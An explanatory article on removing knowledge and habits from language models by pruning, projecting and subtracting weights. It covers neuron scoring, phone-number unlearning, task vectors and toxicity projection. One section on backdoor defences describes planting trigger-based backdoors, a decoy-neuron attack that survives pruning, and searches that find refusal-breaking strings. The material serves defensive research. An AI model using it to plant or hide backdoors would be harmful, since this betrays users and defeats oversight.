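# Removing knowledge and behaviours from language models by pruning and editing their weights

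## What does it mean to remove something from a model by editing its weights?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it multiplies and adds numbers called weights. A model usually has billions of weights, and they store what it learned in training. Weight editing means changing some of them after training to remove one thing, such as a person's phone number, the skill of writing malware or a habit of repeating stereotypes, while keeping everything else. Researchers call this work machine unlearning, knowledge editing or concept erasure, but they do not use these terms consistently.

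Developers want to remove material from models for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. European data protection law, for instance, gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, and a model may have been trained on that data. Developers could remove the material from the training set and train a new model, but for a large model this costs far too much to repeat at every request. They also can't look up the item and delete it as they would in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that there is no clean way to pick out a single piece of information in a model's parameters. A filter around the model is a cheaper way to block unwanted answers, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the filter. Filters therefore don't meet the definition of concept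 erasure in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which requires a change that is robust and persistent, meaning that it lies in the weights, and that leaves other knowledge and capabilities intact.

### Weights, layers and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, each vector has 768 numbers. Most of the computation in a block is multiplication by weight matrices, which are tables of learned numbers that turn an input vector into an output vector. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input text while the weights stay fixed.

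Each block has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. Two of its matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it, and two more determine what information is moved. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the "feed-forward layer", then processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to its input vector, so a token's vector is a running total. After the last block, another matrix converts that total into probabilities for the next token.

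Much of the editing literature rests on one way of writing the MLP layer, which Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, set out as a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector and $m$ is the number of neurons, typically four times the length of $x$, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Neuron $i$ has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. The layer compares $x$ with $k_i$, passes the result through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, and so gets the neuron's activation $a_i$. It then adds up all the output vectors, each weighted by its activation. (The formula leaves out constant terms, and many recent models put an extra gate on $a_i$. The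 sum keeps its form.)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares this to a memory, with the $k_i$ as keys and the $v_i$ as stored values. The comparison is loose, because the weights on the values need not add up to one in an MLP layer, as they do in a textbook key-value memory, and any number of neurons can be active at once.

Geva and colleagues tested whether output vectors carry meaning. They took a random sample of output vectors from two models, listed the 30 tokens whose probability each vector raises most, and asked graduate students to look for a common theme. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. In GPT-2, the students could attach a theme to about 37% of the top tokens, against 16% for random vectors. In the other model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%. So the output vectors carry meaning,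 but nearly two thirds of the GPT-2 tokens fitted no theme the students could find. The task is hard, and Geva and colleagues think the figures are too low. They also showed that the vectors give some control over the model's text, since turning up ten of them cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

The simplest edit is to set $v_i$ to zero, which removes one term from the sum whatever the input. But a concept can be spread over many output vectors, and one vector can mix several concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. Because of it, many methods work with directions in the vector space instead of single neurons, which requires a little linear algebra.

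### Removing a direction from a matrix

A subspace, such as a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space, is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions in a larger vector space. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A rank-one matrix, for example, turns every input into a multiple of a single vector. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it sends to zero.

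Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. Each piece reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.62&1.62\\1.62&1.00\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.38&-0.62\\-0.62&1.00\end{pmatrix}$$

The pieces have sizes of about 3.62 and 1.38. Dropping the smaller one gives the best rank-one approximation of $W$, which is why researchers use SVD to find the few directions that matter most.

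Now suppose that something unwanted reaches this layer along the input direction $u=(1,0)$. A projection removes a vector's component along chosen directions and leaves the rest. For the single direction $u$, the matrix that does this is $I-uu^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Building it into the weights gives

$$W'=W(I-uu^{\top})=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
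|---|---|---|
| $u=(1,0)$, to be removed | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1), to be kept | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8), to be kept | (2.6, 2.2) | (0.8, 1.6) |

The edit works as intended on the first two inputs. The input (0.6, 0.8) is also part of the knowledge worth keeping, but the edit removes most of its first output number. For any input $x$, the edit subtracts $(u\cdot x)\,Wu$ from the output, which is the overlap between $x$ and the removed direction $u$, multiplied by the layer's original output for $u$. For (0.6, 0.8), that is 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1.8, 0.6). Only inputs at right angles to $u$ keep their original output.

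Even a better-chosen edit may be unable to protect every input worth keeping. An edit adds some change $D$ to $W$, and an input $x$ keeps its old output exactly when $Dx=0$, that is, when $x$ lies in the null space of $D$. In the toy layer, (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) span the whole plane, so the only $D$ that preserves both outputs is zero. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and so leave far more room for an edit, but each independent direction we protect still leaves one fewer for the edit to use.

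Projection also works on the output side. The product $(I-uu^{\top})W$ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the output of a layer with these weights has no component along $u$ for any input.

A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so if $W'$ were the whole layer, the input $u$ would come out as $u+0=u$ and remain available to every later layer. The edit has deleted only what this layer did with the direction, and the direction itself is still in the model.

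### What one might want to remove

In the toy example, we already knew which direction to remove. In practice, people describe what they want removed in ordinary words, and the target can be any of four kinds.

A training example is a particular piece of text that the model trained on, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. A fact is harder to isolate, because it may appear in thousands of documents or follow from other facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should lose "Paris is the capital of France" may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A skill, such as writing code or using a certain software tool, is a general competence that doesn't come from any single text. A behavioural habit is a tendency in how the model responds, such as using toxic language or stereotyping. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026),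 in *Multilingual Amnesia*, note that such behaviour often doesn't come from a single data point.

A request to remove a training example identifies what has to be removed. For other targets, somebody must decide how much to remove, and reasonable people will disagree. For example, a model that must not help with bombs could lose only the step-by-step instructions, or a good part of its chemistry too. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that facts and capabilities may come from records that nobody can identify, so the request has to define both what to remove and how to judge the removal.

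An edit can easily remove one kind of target and leave another. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and now has to remove them. An edit might stop the model from answering those problems but leave intact any general improvement in mathematics that it gained from the solutions.

### Three standards of success

In experiments, researchers define the target with two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples whose content the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which its performance should stay the same. Strictly, the forget set is part of the training data, but for a fact or a skill it is more often a list of questions written for the experiment.

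Specificity is how well an edit preserves knowledge other than its target. Xu and colleagues tested this with ToolDelete, a method for removing a model's ability to use selected software tools. With a fifth of the tools marked for deletion, the model's score on those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score on the others went from 73.1 to 73.3. Tests of specificity should cover knowledge close to the target as well as far from it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use both a broad exam of general knowledge and questions from a domain similar to the erased concept. The projection example suggests why the questions from the similar domain are the harder test, because related inputs are likely to overlap more with whatever the edit removed.

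What counts as success on the target itself is more contentious. Three standards are in use.

The weakest form of removal is non-disclosure, which means the model no longer shows the knowledge or behaviour when someone asks in the usual way. This is easy to measure, but a model can achieve it just by refusing to answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the result behavioural suppression and warns that the knowledge may remain in the parameters, where a cleverly worded prompt could extract it.

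Non-recoverability is a stricter requirement, under which the information must be gone from the weights so that nobody can recover it from them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines this precisely. For a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, changing the true answer should not predictably change the weights after removal. In symbols, $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after removal, and $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

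Measuring that directly would mean training many models on many versions of history. A practical substitute is a relearning test, which briefly trains the edited model on related text and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. Because this training could teach the answers again, Deeb and Roger split the removed facts into two groups, chosen so that learning one gives no clues about the other. They retrain on one group (628 facts in their experiments) and test on the other (157). If accuracy on the second group recovers, those facts were still in the weights. If it stays near chance, that is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, since another attack might still recover them.

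Under the remaining standard, retraining equivalence, the edited model should match one trained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves randomness, so the comparison is between probability distributions over models. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the forget set, exact unlearning requires the edited model to have the same distribution as a model trained on $D\setminus F$, the remaining data. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions.

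Retraining equivalence does not guarantee the other two, though it sounds like the strictest of the three. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. A retrained model may also produce any fact that the remaining data imply. Conversely, a model that refuses every question about the forget set passes a test of non-disclosure but behaves quite unlike a retrained model, which would often give a partly correct or at least sensible answer.

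Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for retraining equivalence. That seems right when someone asks for training examples to be removed, because the standard matches what they want. It is of little use for a dangerous skill, since there may be no list of records to leave out, and the worry is recoverability, or whether somebody with the weights can bring the skill back.

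### Training against a loss, or changing chosen weights

Most methods reach for these goals by further training. They define a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible, with one term for each set:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

In the simplest case, gradient ascent, the forget term rewards errors on the forget set, the retain term penalises damage elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training then adjusts whichever weights reduce the total, usually all of them a little. This can be done without knowing where the knowledge is stored, but it also leaves nobody knowing what has changed. The retain term protects only the kind of material that the retain set contains. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who propose a rival approach, object that such training disturbs many unrelated parameters and often leaves intact the ones that encode the knowledge.

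Parameter-specific methods first identify the weights or directions that carry the target, a step called localisation, and then change only those. They may zero out neurons, project a direction out of a matrix, compute a replacement value by formula or, as in UNLEARN, subtract a low-rank matrix trained on the unwanted task. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues use the terms pruning and "weight surgery". These methods are attractive because one can write down exactly what the edit did, as with $W'$ above, but they depend on having found the right weights or directions.

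In practice the two approaches overlap. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) treats how to change parameters and which parameters to change as independent choices that researchers can combine freely. For example, a widely used method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model on a two-part loss but updates only three neighbouring layers. One part of the loss pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector, and the other holds the activations for retain-set text in place. UNLEARN instead produces the matrix by training and then removes it by subtraction.

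Surveys classify the same methods differently. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, group methods by where they intervene, so they put fine-tuning the weights with special objectives in the same class as subtracting directions from the weights. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, group methods by intention. They list gradient ascent among the methods meant to remove knowledge, though they find no theory that guarantees it does. They list neuron pruning among the methods meant only to suppress knowledge, even though it deletes weights outright.

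## Can a skill be deleted by switching off neurons?

Neuron pruning sets all the weights of some neurons to zero and leaves the rest of the model alone. The hard part is choosing the neurons. Deleting those most active on code is a poor way to stop a model from writing code, because many of them are just as active on ordinary English. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) therefore used a method they called selective pruning, which ranks neurons by comparing their activity on two sets of text.

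### Scoring neurons by their activity

The procedure starts by recording every neuron's activations as the model processes a forget set, such as code from GitHub, and a retain set, such as general text with most of the code filtered out. Most activations are close to zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a neuron's resting value and measure the neuron's importance by how far its activations depart from zero.

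They tried four measures. In the table, $z(d)$ is the neuron's activation at token $d$, $\bar z$ is its mean and $N$ is the number of tokens. The last two columns give the results for two imaginary neurons over four tokens.

| Measure | Formula | Activations 0, 0, 0, 4 | Activations 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | share of tokens with $z(d)>0$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean absolute activation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_d \lvert z(d)\rvert$ | 1 | 1 |
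| Root mean square | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d z(d)^2}$ | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d (z(d)-\bar z)^2}$ | 1.73 | 0 |

The standard deviation gives the steady neuron no importance, on the grounds that an activation that never changes carries no information about the text. Mean absolute activation worked most reliably across models, and the main results use it.

A neuron's score is its importance on the forget set divided by its importance on the retain set, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

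$$\mathrm{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

Here is a toy case with three neurons and $\epsilon=0.01$:

| Neuron | Importance on code | Importance on general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.2 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.001 | 4.5 |

The method deletes neuron A first. Neuron B is the most active of the three on code, but the method keeps it because it is nearly as active on general text. Neuron C is barely active. Without $\epsilon$ it would score 50 and rank first, although deleting it would change almost nothing.

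A neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to its layer's output, but the score is based only on the activation $a_i$, not on the output vector $v_i$. A very active neuron with a tiny output vector can therefore rank high while having little effect on the text.

Each round deletes the top-scoring 2% of neurons by zeroing their input weights, output weights and constant terms. The procedure then remeasures the activations and recomputes the scores, because earlier research had found that when one part of a model is removed, another part sometimes takes over its function. Scores from the intact model would not reflect this change. Rescoring made little difference in the early rounds, when deleting the same number of neurons in a single step did slightly better, if anything. With heavier pruning, the single-step version behaved strangely, with accuracy on code sometimes rising as more neurons were deleted.

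### What selective pruning achieved

Pochinkov and Schoots tested OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights that Meta released in 2022. They measured accuracy as how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. When they cut accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. When they stopped earlier, accuracy fell by about 35% on code and by 5% on general text.

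Neither trade-off is very good. The stronger edit badly damages the model, which loses a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text. The milder edit leaves most of the accuracy on code, though next-token accuracy only loosely measures coding skill. One wrong token can break a program, so a 35% fall in accuracy may cause a larger fall in the share of programs that work.

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned either MLP neurons or attention neurons, by which they mean single dimensions inside an attention head. To compare these targets within a model, they used the largest gap between the drop in performance on code and the drop on general text across 50 rounds of pruning.

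| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 points | 28.4 points |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

MLP neurons are the better target in every model except Pythia. Pythia is also the only one trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random activations during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over spare neurons, making skills harder to separate, but they now suspect that it makes neurons specialise. This is only a guess, because the comparison covers four models that differ in many other ways.

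Skills are also harder to separate when they are similar. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Removing one dangerous part of a useful subject is more like separating Python from other languages.

The method also reduced toxic language. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, with little effect on how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in one step cut the share from 1.5% to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6 to 33.0. After a second step, the MMLU score was zero and the model produced gibberish. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute this to the loss of a few "critical neurons" in the MLP layers, perhaps ones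 with very large activations. They did not test whether retraining would restore a pruned skill.

### Scoring neurons by their effect

A neuron's activity shows only that it responds to a text. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to measure what each neuron contributes to the answer. They wanted to remove private data, such as phone numbers, from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They had trained it on the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, until it memorised some of the phone numbers.

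Let $Y$ be the private text, $X$ its context and $\beta$ the neuron's normal activation. DEPN raises the activation from zero to $\beta$ in $m=20$ steps and adds up how steeply the probability of $Y$ changes along the way:

$$\mathrm{Att}(n)=\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial P(Y\mid X,a_n)}{\partial a_n}\right|_{a_n=j\beta/m}$$

The sum approximates an integral that equals the probability of $Y$ with the neuron on minus its probability with the neuron off. So the score estimates the effect of switching off this one neuron, but not the effect of switching off many together. It also has no counterpart to the retain set in selective pruning, so a neuron that matters to everything can score as high as a specialised one. To remove several items at once, DEPN finds the highest-scoring neurons for each item, then sets the activations of those selected for the most items to zero.

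Wu and colleagues measured how much a model leaked phone numbers by their exposure, which is $\log_2$ of the number of possible phone numbers minus $\log_2$ of the true number's rank when the model orders them all by likelihood. Each point of exposure lost doubles the rank. Switching off 200 neurons cut average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which moved a typical number about 60 times further down the list. The model's predictions on other emails barely got worse. But the edited model clearly retained some information about the numbers, since a BERT that had never seen the emails had an exposure of only 1.58.

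In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues switched off 200 neurons at random, and exposure fell from 15.54 to 12.48, about half of DEPN's reduction. Much of DEPN's effect therefore comes from disturbing the model, regardless of which neurons are switched off. The reduction also depended on the prompt's wording. For numbers that followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with those words, but only from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at". Wu and colleagues call this robust because exposure fell for every wording, but a fall of 0.2 protects nobody. With 1,000 phone numbers to remove, switching off 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03.

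*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) presents SANI, a method that doesn't score neurons. It resets a random half of the neurons in a model's last layer, then retrains the model on its old data, leaving out the prediction of blacklisted terms. So the retraining determines which terms the model forgets. In BERT and a small GPT-2, the number of sensitive terms that the models reproduced dropped sharply after one pass through the data.

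### Whole neurons or single weights

In the smallest GPT-2, an MLP neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. Neuron pruning deletes all of them. Deleting a single outgoing weight would stop the neuron from changing one of the 768 numbers in a token's vector but leave its other effects unchanged. In principle, deleting individual weights could preserve the useful effects of a neuron that serves several purposes.

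Pruning individual weights is also much harder to do well. There are far more weights than neurons, and a weight has no activation of its own to measure. Established methods for ranking single weights use second derivatives of the loss, which take a great deal of computation in large models. Selective pruning needs only the activations, and Pochinkov and Schoots ran their experiments on one consumer graphics card.

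They also tried a coarser unit, the whole attention head, but not single weights. After 20 rounds, and on a more lenient measure of accuracy, the largest gap between code and general text in OPT-1.3B was 15.1 points for whole heads, 37.6 for attention neurons and 65.6 for MLP neurons. So within the attention layers, smaller units separated code from general text more cleanly. Single weights might do better still, but we can't tell from these results.

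### Pruning backdoors

Security researchers were pruning neurons to remove unwanted behaviour well before anyone applied the idea to skills in language models. They wanted to remove backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The defender usually doesn't know the trigger and so has no forget set. Without one, the defender can compute only the denominator of the score above, the neuron's importance on harmless data.

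In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) planted backdoors in networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The face network, for example, identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. They then ran clean inputs through each network and deleted the least active neurons in one late layer until accuracy had dropped by about 4%. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

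They then found a way to defeat their own defence. An attacker can prune the inactive neurons first, train the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restore the pruned neurons as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys, and the backdoor survives. When this attack was used on the speech network, lowering its success rate to the same level reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 55%.

Liu and colleagues then pruned the network and briefly retrained it on clean data. Retraining alone often fails because an ordinary backdoor sits in neurons that are inactive on clean data, and these receive no updates. Pruning removes those neurons. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into active neurons, retraining changes their weights. With both steps, the attack success rate fell to 2% or less for face and speech recognition against both kinds of backdoor. For traffic signs it was still 29% and 37%, though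 any misreading of the sign counted as a success in that test. Liu and colleagues offer no guarantee, since an attacker might find weights that preserve the backdoor through retraining.

Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes a version that prunes as many neurons as it can, up to 95%, without lowering clean performance by more than 2.5%. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, apply the same principle to attention heads and compare six ways of finding the least informative ones. Using gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two other approaches worked better when it was a style of writing.

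Li, Han and colleagues (2026) introduce DeCNIP, the newest method for text generators, in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. It first tries to get a forget set by searching for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing that string with its average activation on normal prompts. It selects neurons whose activation rises sharply in both absolute and relative terms, along with some whose activation changes sign, and multiplies their weights by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 is full deletion. Across six open models with up to 70 billion weights, changing 0.1% of the neurons cut the backdoor attack's success rate by more than 95%, so an attack that had worked 60% of the time would then work at most 3% of the time. The models kept about 97% of their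 normal performance.

This depends on the search finding something close enough to the real trigger. An exact match may not be necessary. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of harmful requests, and the fragment "BadM" still worked on 32%. But when Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found general-purpose strings that break down a model's refusals, seemingly through a different mechanism from the backdoor. DeCNIP's search is also gradient-based, so in some models it may lead to pruning the wrong neurons.

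### Newer scores and gentler edits

Some of the work since 2025 keeps deletion and changes the score. Models that accept images raise a special problem, because a model may stop answering questions about a person's photograph and still answer the same questions in plain text. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, address this with a method called MANU. It rewrites the four importance measures to compare a neuron's activations on images with text, $\bar Z_{\text{multi}}$, and on text alone, $\bar Z_{\text{text}}$. The first becomes

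$$I_{\text{abs}}=\frac{\lvert \bar Z_{\text{multi}}-\bar Z_{\text{text}}\rvert}{\bar Z_{\text{multi}}+\bar Z_{\text{text}}+\epsilon}$$

MANU adds up the four measures for the forget set and divides the sum by the same total for the retain set. The choice is a little odd because a neuron that responds equally to a person's photograph and name gets zero on this measure, yet it looks like a good candidate for deletion.

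MANU worked only when it pruned a small share of neurons. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, pruning 2% of neurons lowered accuracy on the invented people to be forgotten from 49.2% to 38.4%, and on those to be kept from 46.7% to 44.9%. Pruning 10% lowered accuracy to 34.8% and 34.2%, so the extra pruning reduced accuracy about three times as much on the people to be kept as on those to be forgotten.

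Other researchers have stopped deleting neurons. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried selective pruning on models from the Llama and Gemma families. They could remove school mathematics and keep Python coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of the neurons pruned. They suspect that the two skills share neurons. But 0.01% is only about 35 neurons in Llama-2-7B, so the critical neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots found in the same model seem at least as good an explanation.

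Their alternative, Neuron Adjust, alters activations while the model runs. For each neuron it estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the input to the activation function, once on the forget set ($f$) and once on the retain set ($r$). When a value $v$ looks more typical of the forget set, the method will probably replace it with

$$v'=\mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

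Suppose a neuron's values average 3 on code, with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 4 then becomes 0.5, which is ordinary for mathematics, and the neuron still works for mathematics, the skill to be kept.

Li and colleagues got their best results with their second method, Key Space Detection, which makes the model abstain from answering. It draws a box around the MLP activations that are typical of the unwanted skill. If a question's activations fall inside the box, the model replies "Your query is not valid." On most tasks this cut the target skill by over 80% and other abilities by less than 10%. The method is a filter, so it achieves only non-disclosure. It leaves the weights unchanged, as does Neuron Adjust.

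*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) changes the weights by retraining the model. It adapts DEPN's scores to models that generate text and marks the highest-scoring neurons in each layer as critical. SIMU's "neurons" are the outputs of an MLP layer, whereas DEPN and selective pruning use the units in the middle of the layer. SIMU then trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. Within the MLP layers, it updates only the weights of critical neurons, but the attention layers can also change.

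Agarwal and colleagues compared SIMU with the same training without the restriction, using questions about invented authors. With SIMU, LLaMA2-7B forgot less and retained more. It correctly answered 20% of the questions it was meant to forget, against 10% without the restriction, and 78% of those it was meant to retain, against 72%. The smaller OLMo-1B forgot more with SIMU (10% against 23%) and retained slightly less (76% against 78%).

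Retraining also changes which neurons are worth editing. Selective pruning avoids neurons that are important for both sets, since deleting them harms performance on both. SIMU did slightly better when it included these neurons, presumably because training can adjust a shared neuron without silencing it. The result is still far from that of a model retrained without the forget set. On another test, OLMo-1B answered the forget questions by repeating "161616" endlessly.

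The scores hardly narrowed the search in the smaller model, OLMo-1B. On the invented authors, SIMU marked 29,554 of its 32,768 neurons (90%) as critical, compared with 722 of 131,072 (about 0.6%) in LLaMA2-7B. Agarwal and colleagues had set a lower threshold for OLMo-1B on this test, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. On their other test, they set a higher threshold for OLMo-1B than for LLaMA2-7B, and SIMU still marked 70% of the neurons in OLMo-1B and 1.4% in LLaMA2-7B.

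## Can an unwanted habit be subtracted or projected out of the weights?

Researchers measure the removal of a habit, such as toxic language, by how much less often the model shows it. This differs from removing knowledge. The developers of a model that moderates online comments, for example, would want it to stop writing insults but still recognise them. A habit also has no list of facts to delete, so researchers collect examples of the behaviour, often paired with harmless ones, and look for the difference the behaviour makes to the model's weights or activations.

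### Subtracting a task vector

The simplest method begins by making the habit worse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, train a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour and then subtract the original weights from the new ones. They call the result a task vector. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the weights after this extra training, the edit is

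$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\tau$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.80 after training on toxic text. Its entry in $\tau$ is 0.30, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the edited weight is $0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.35$. The edit moves every weight in the opposite direction from the training. If the training made the model more toxic, a very small step in the opposite direction should make it less toxic. A larger step is not guaranteed to, so Ilharco and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out data.

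They tried the method on GPT-2 Large, using online comments with high toxicity ratings. They had each version of the model write a thousand texts and counted the toxic ones with a classifier. To check for side effects, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
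| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size applied | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0% | over 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the edit matters here. In DEPN's control experiment, by contrast, switching off random neurons produced about half the effect. Gradient ascent removed all toxic text, but only by destroying the model.

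A task vector contains everything the extra training changed, including what the model learned about online comments in general. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that in Llama 2 7B, plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity much without harming reasoning and general knowledge. It instead compares the toxic vector with those of seven other models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part that the toxic vector doesn't share with them. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

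### Projecting out toxic directions

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ProFS, a method that needs no extra training. It finds toxic directions in the model's activations and removes them from the MLP weights.

The method starts with pairs of sentences, each made up of a harmless sentence from Wikipedia and a toxic counterpart that a language model generated. At a given layer, the model being edited represents each sentence as a vector. Let $X^+$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors for the toxic sentences, and $X^-$ the corresponding matrix for the harmless ones. The difference $X^+-X^-$ cancels much of what the sentences in each pair share, such as their topic.

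The difference still contains a large component along $\mu$, the average of the harmless vectors. When Uppaal and colleagues looked up which tokens $\mu$ promotes, they found commas and words like "the" and "and". ProFS therefore projects this direction out of the differences, so that the later edit will leave it alone:

$$T=(X^+-X^-)\left(I-\frac{\mu\mu^{\top}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

An SVD of $T$ then gives the directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ along which the pairs differ most. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the first two promote swear words, while the third and fourth promote general topics such as politics. ProFS keeps the first $k$ directions, with $k=2$ for this model and 10 for larger ones, and projects them out of the matrix that writes the MLP layer's output:

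$$W'=\left(I-\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_iv_i^{\top}\right)W$$

It repeats this from layer 11 upwards, because edits to the lower layers did more damage.

In a toy example, activations have three numbers, the first tracking common words and the second toxicity. Two pairs differ by (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), and $\mu$ points along the first axis. Removing $\mu$ leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so SVD finds the second axis and the edit deletes toxicity. Without that step, the leading direction would be about (0.89, 0.46, 0), and the edit would mostly delete common words.

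The same thing happens in a real model, GPT-2 Medium. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity tripled and the model wrote nonsense. The full method lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5.

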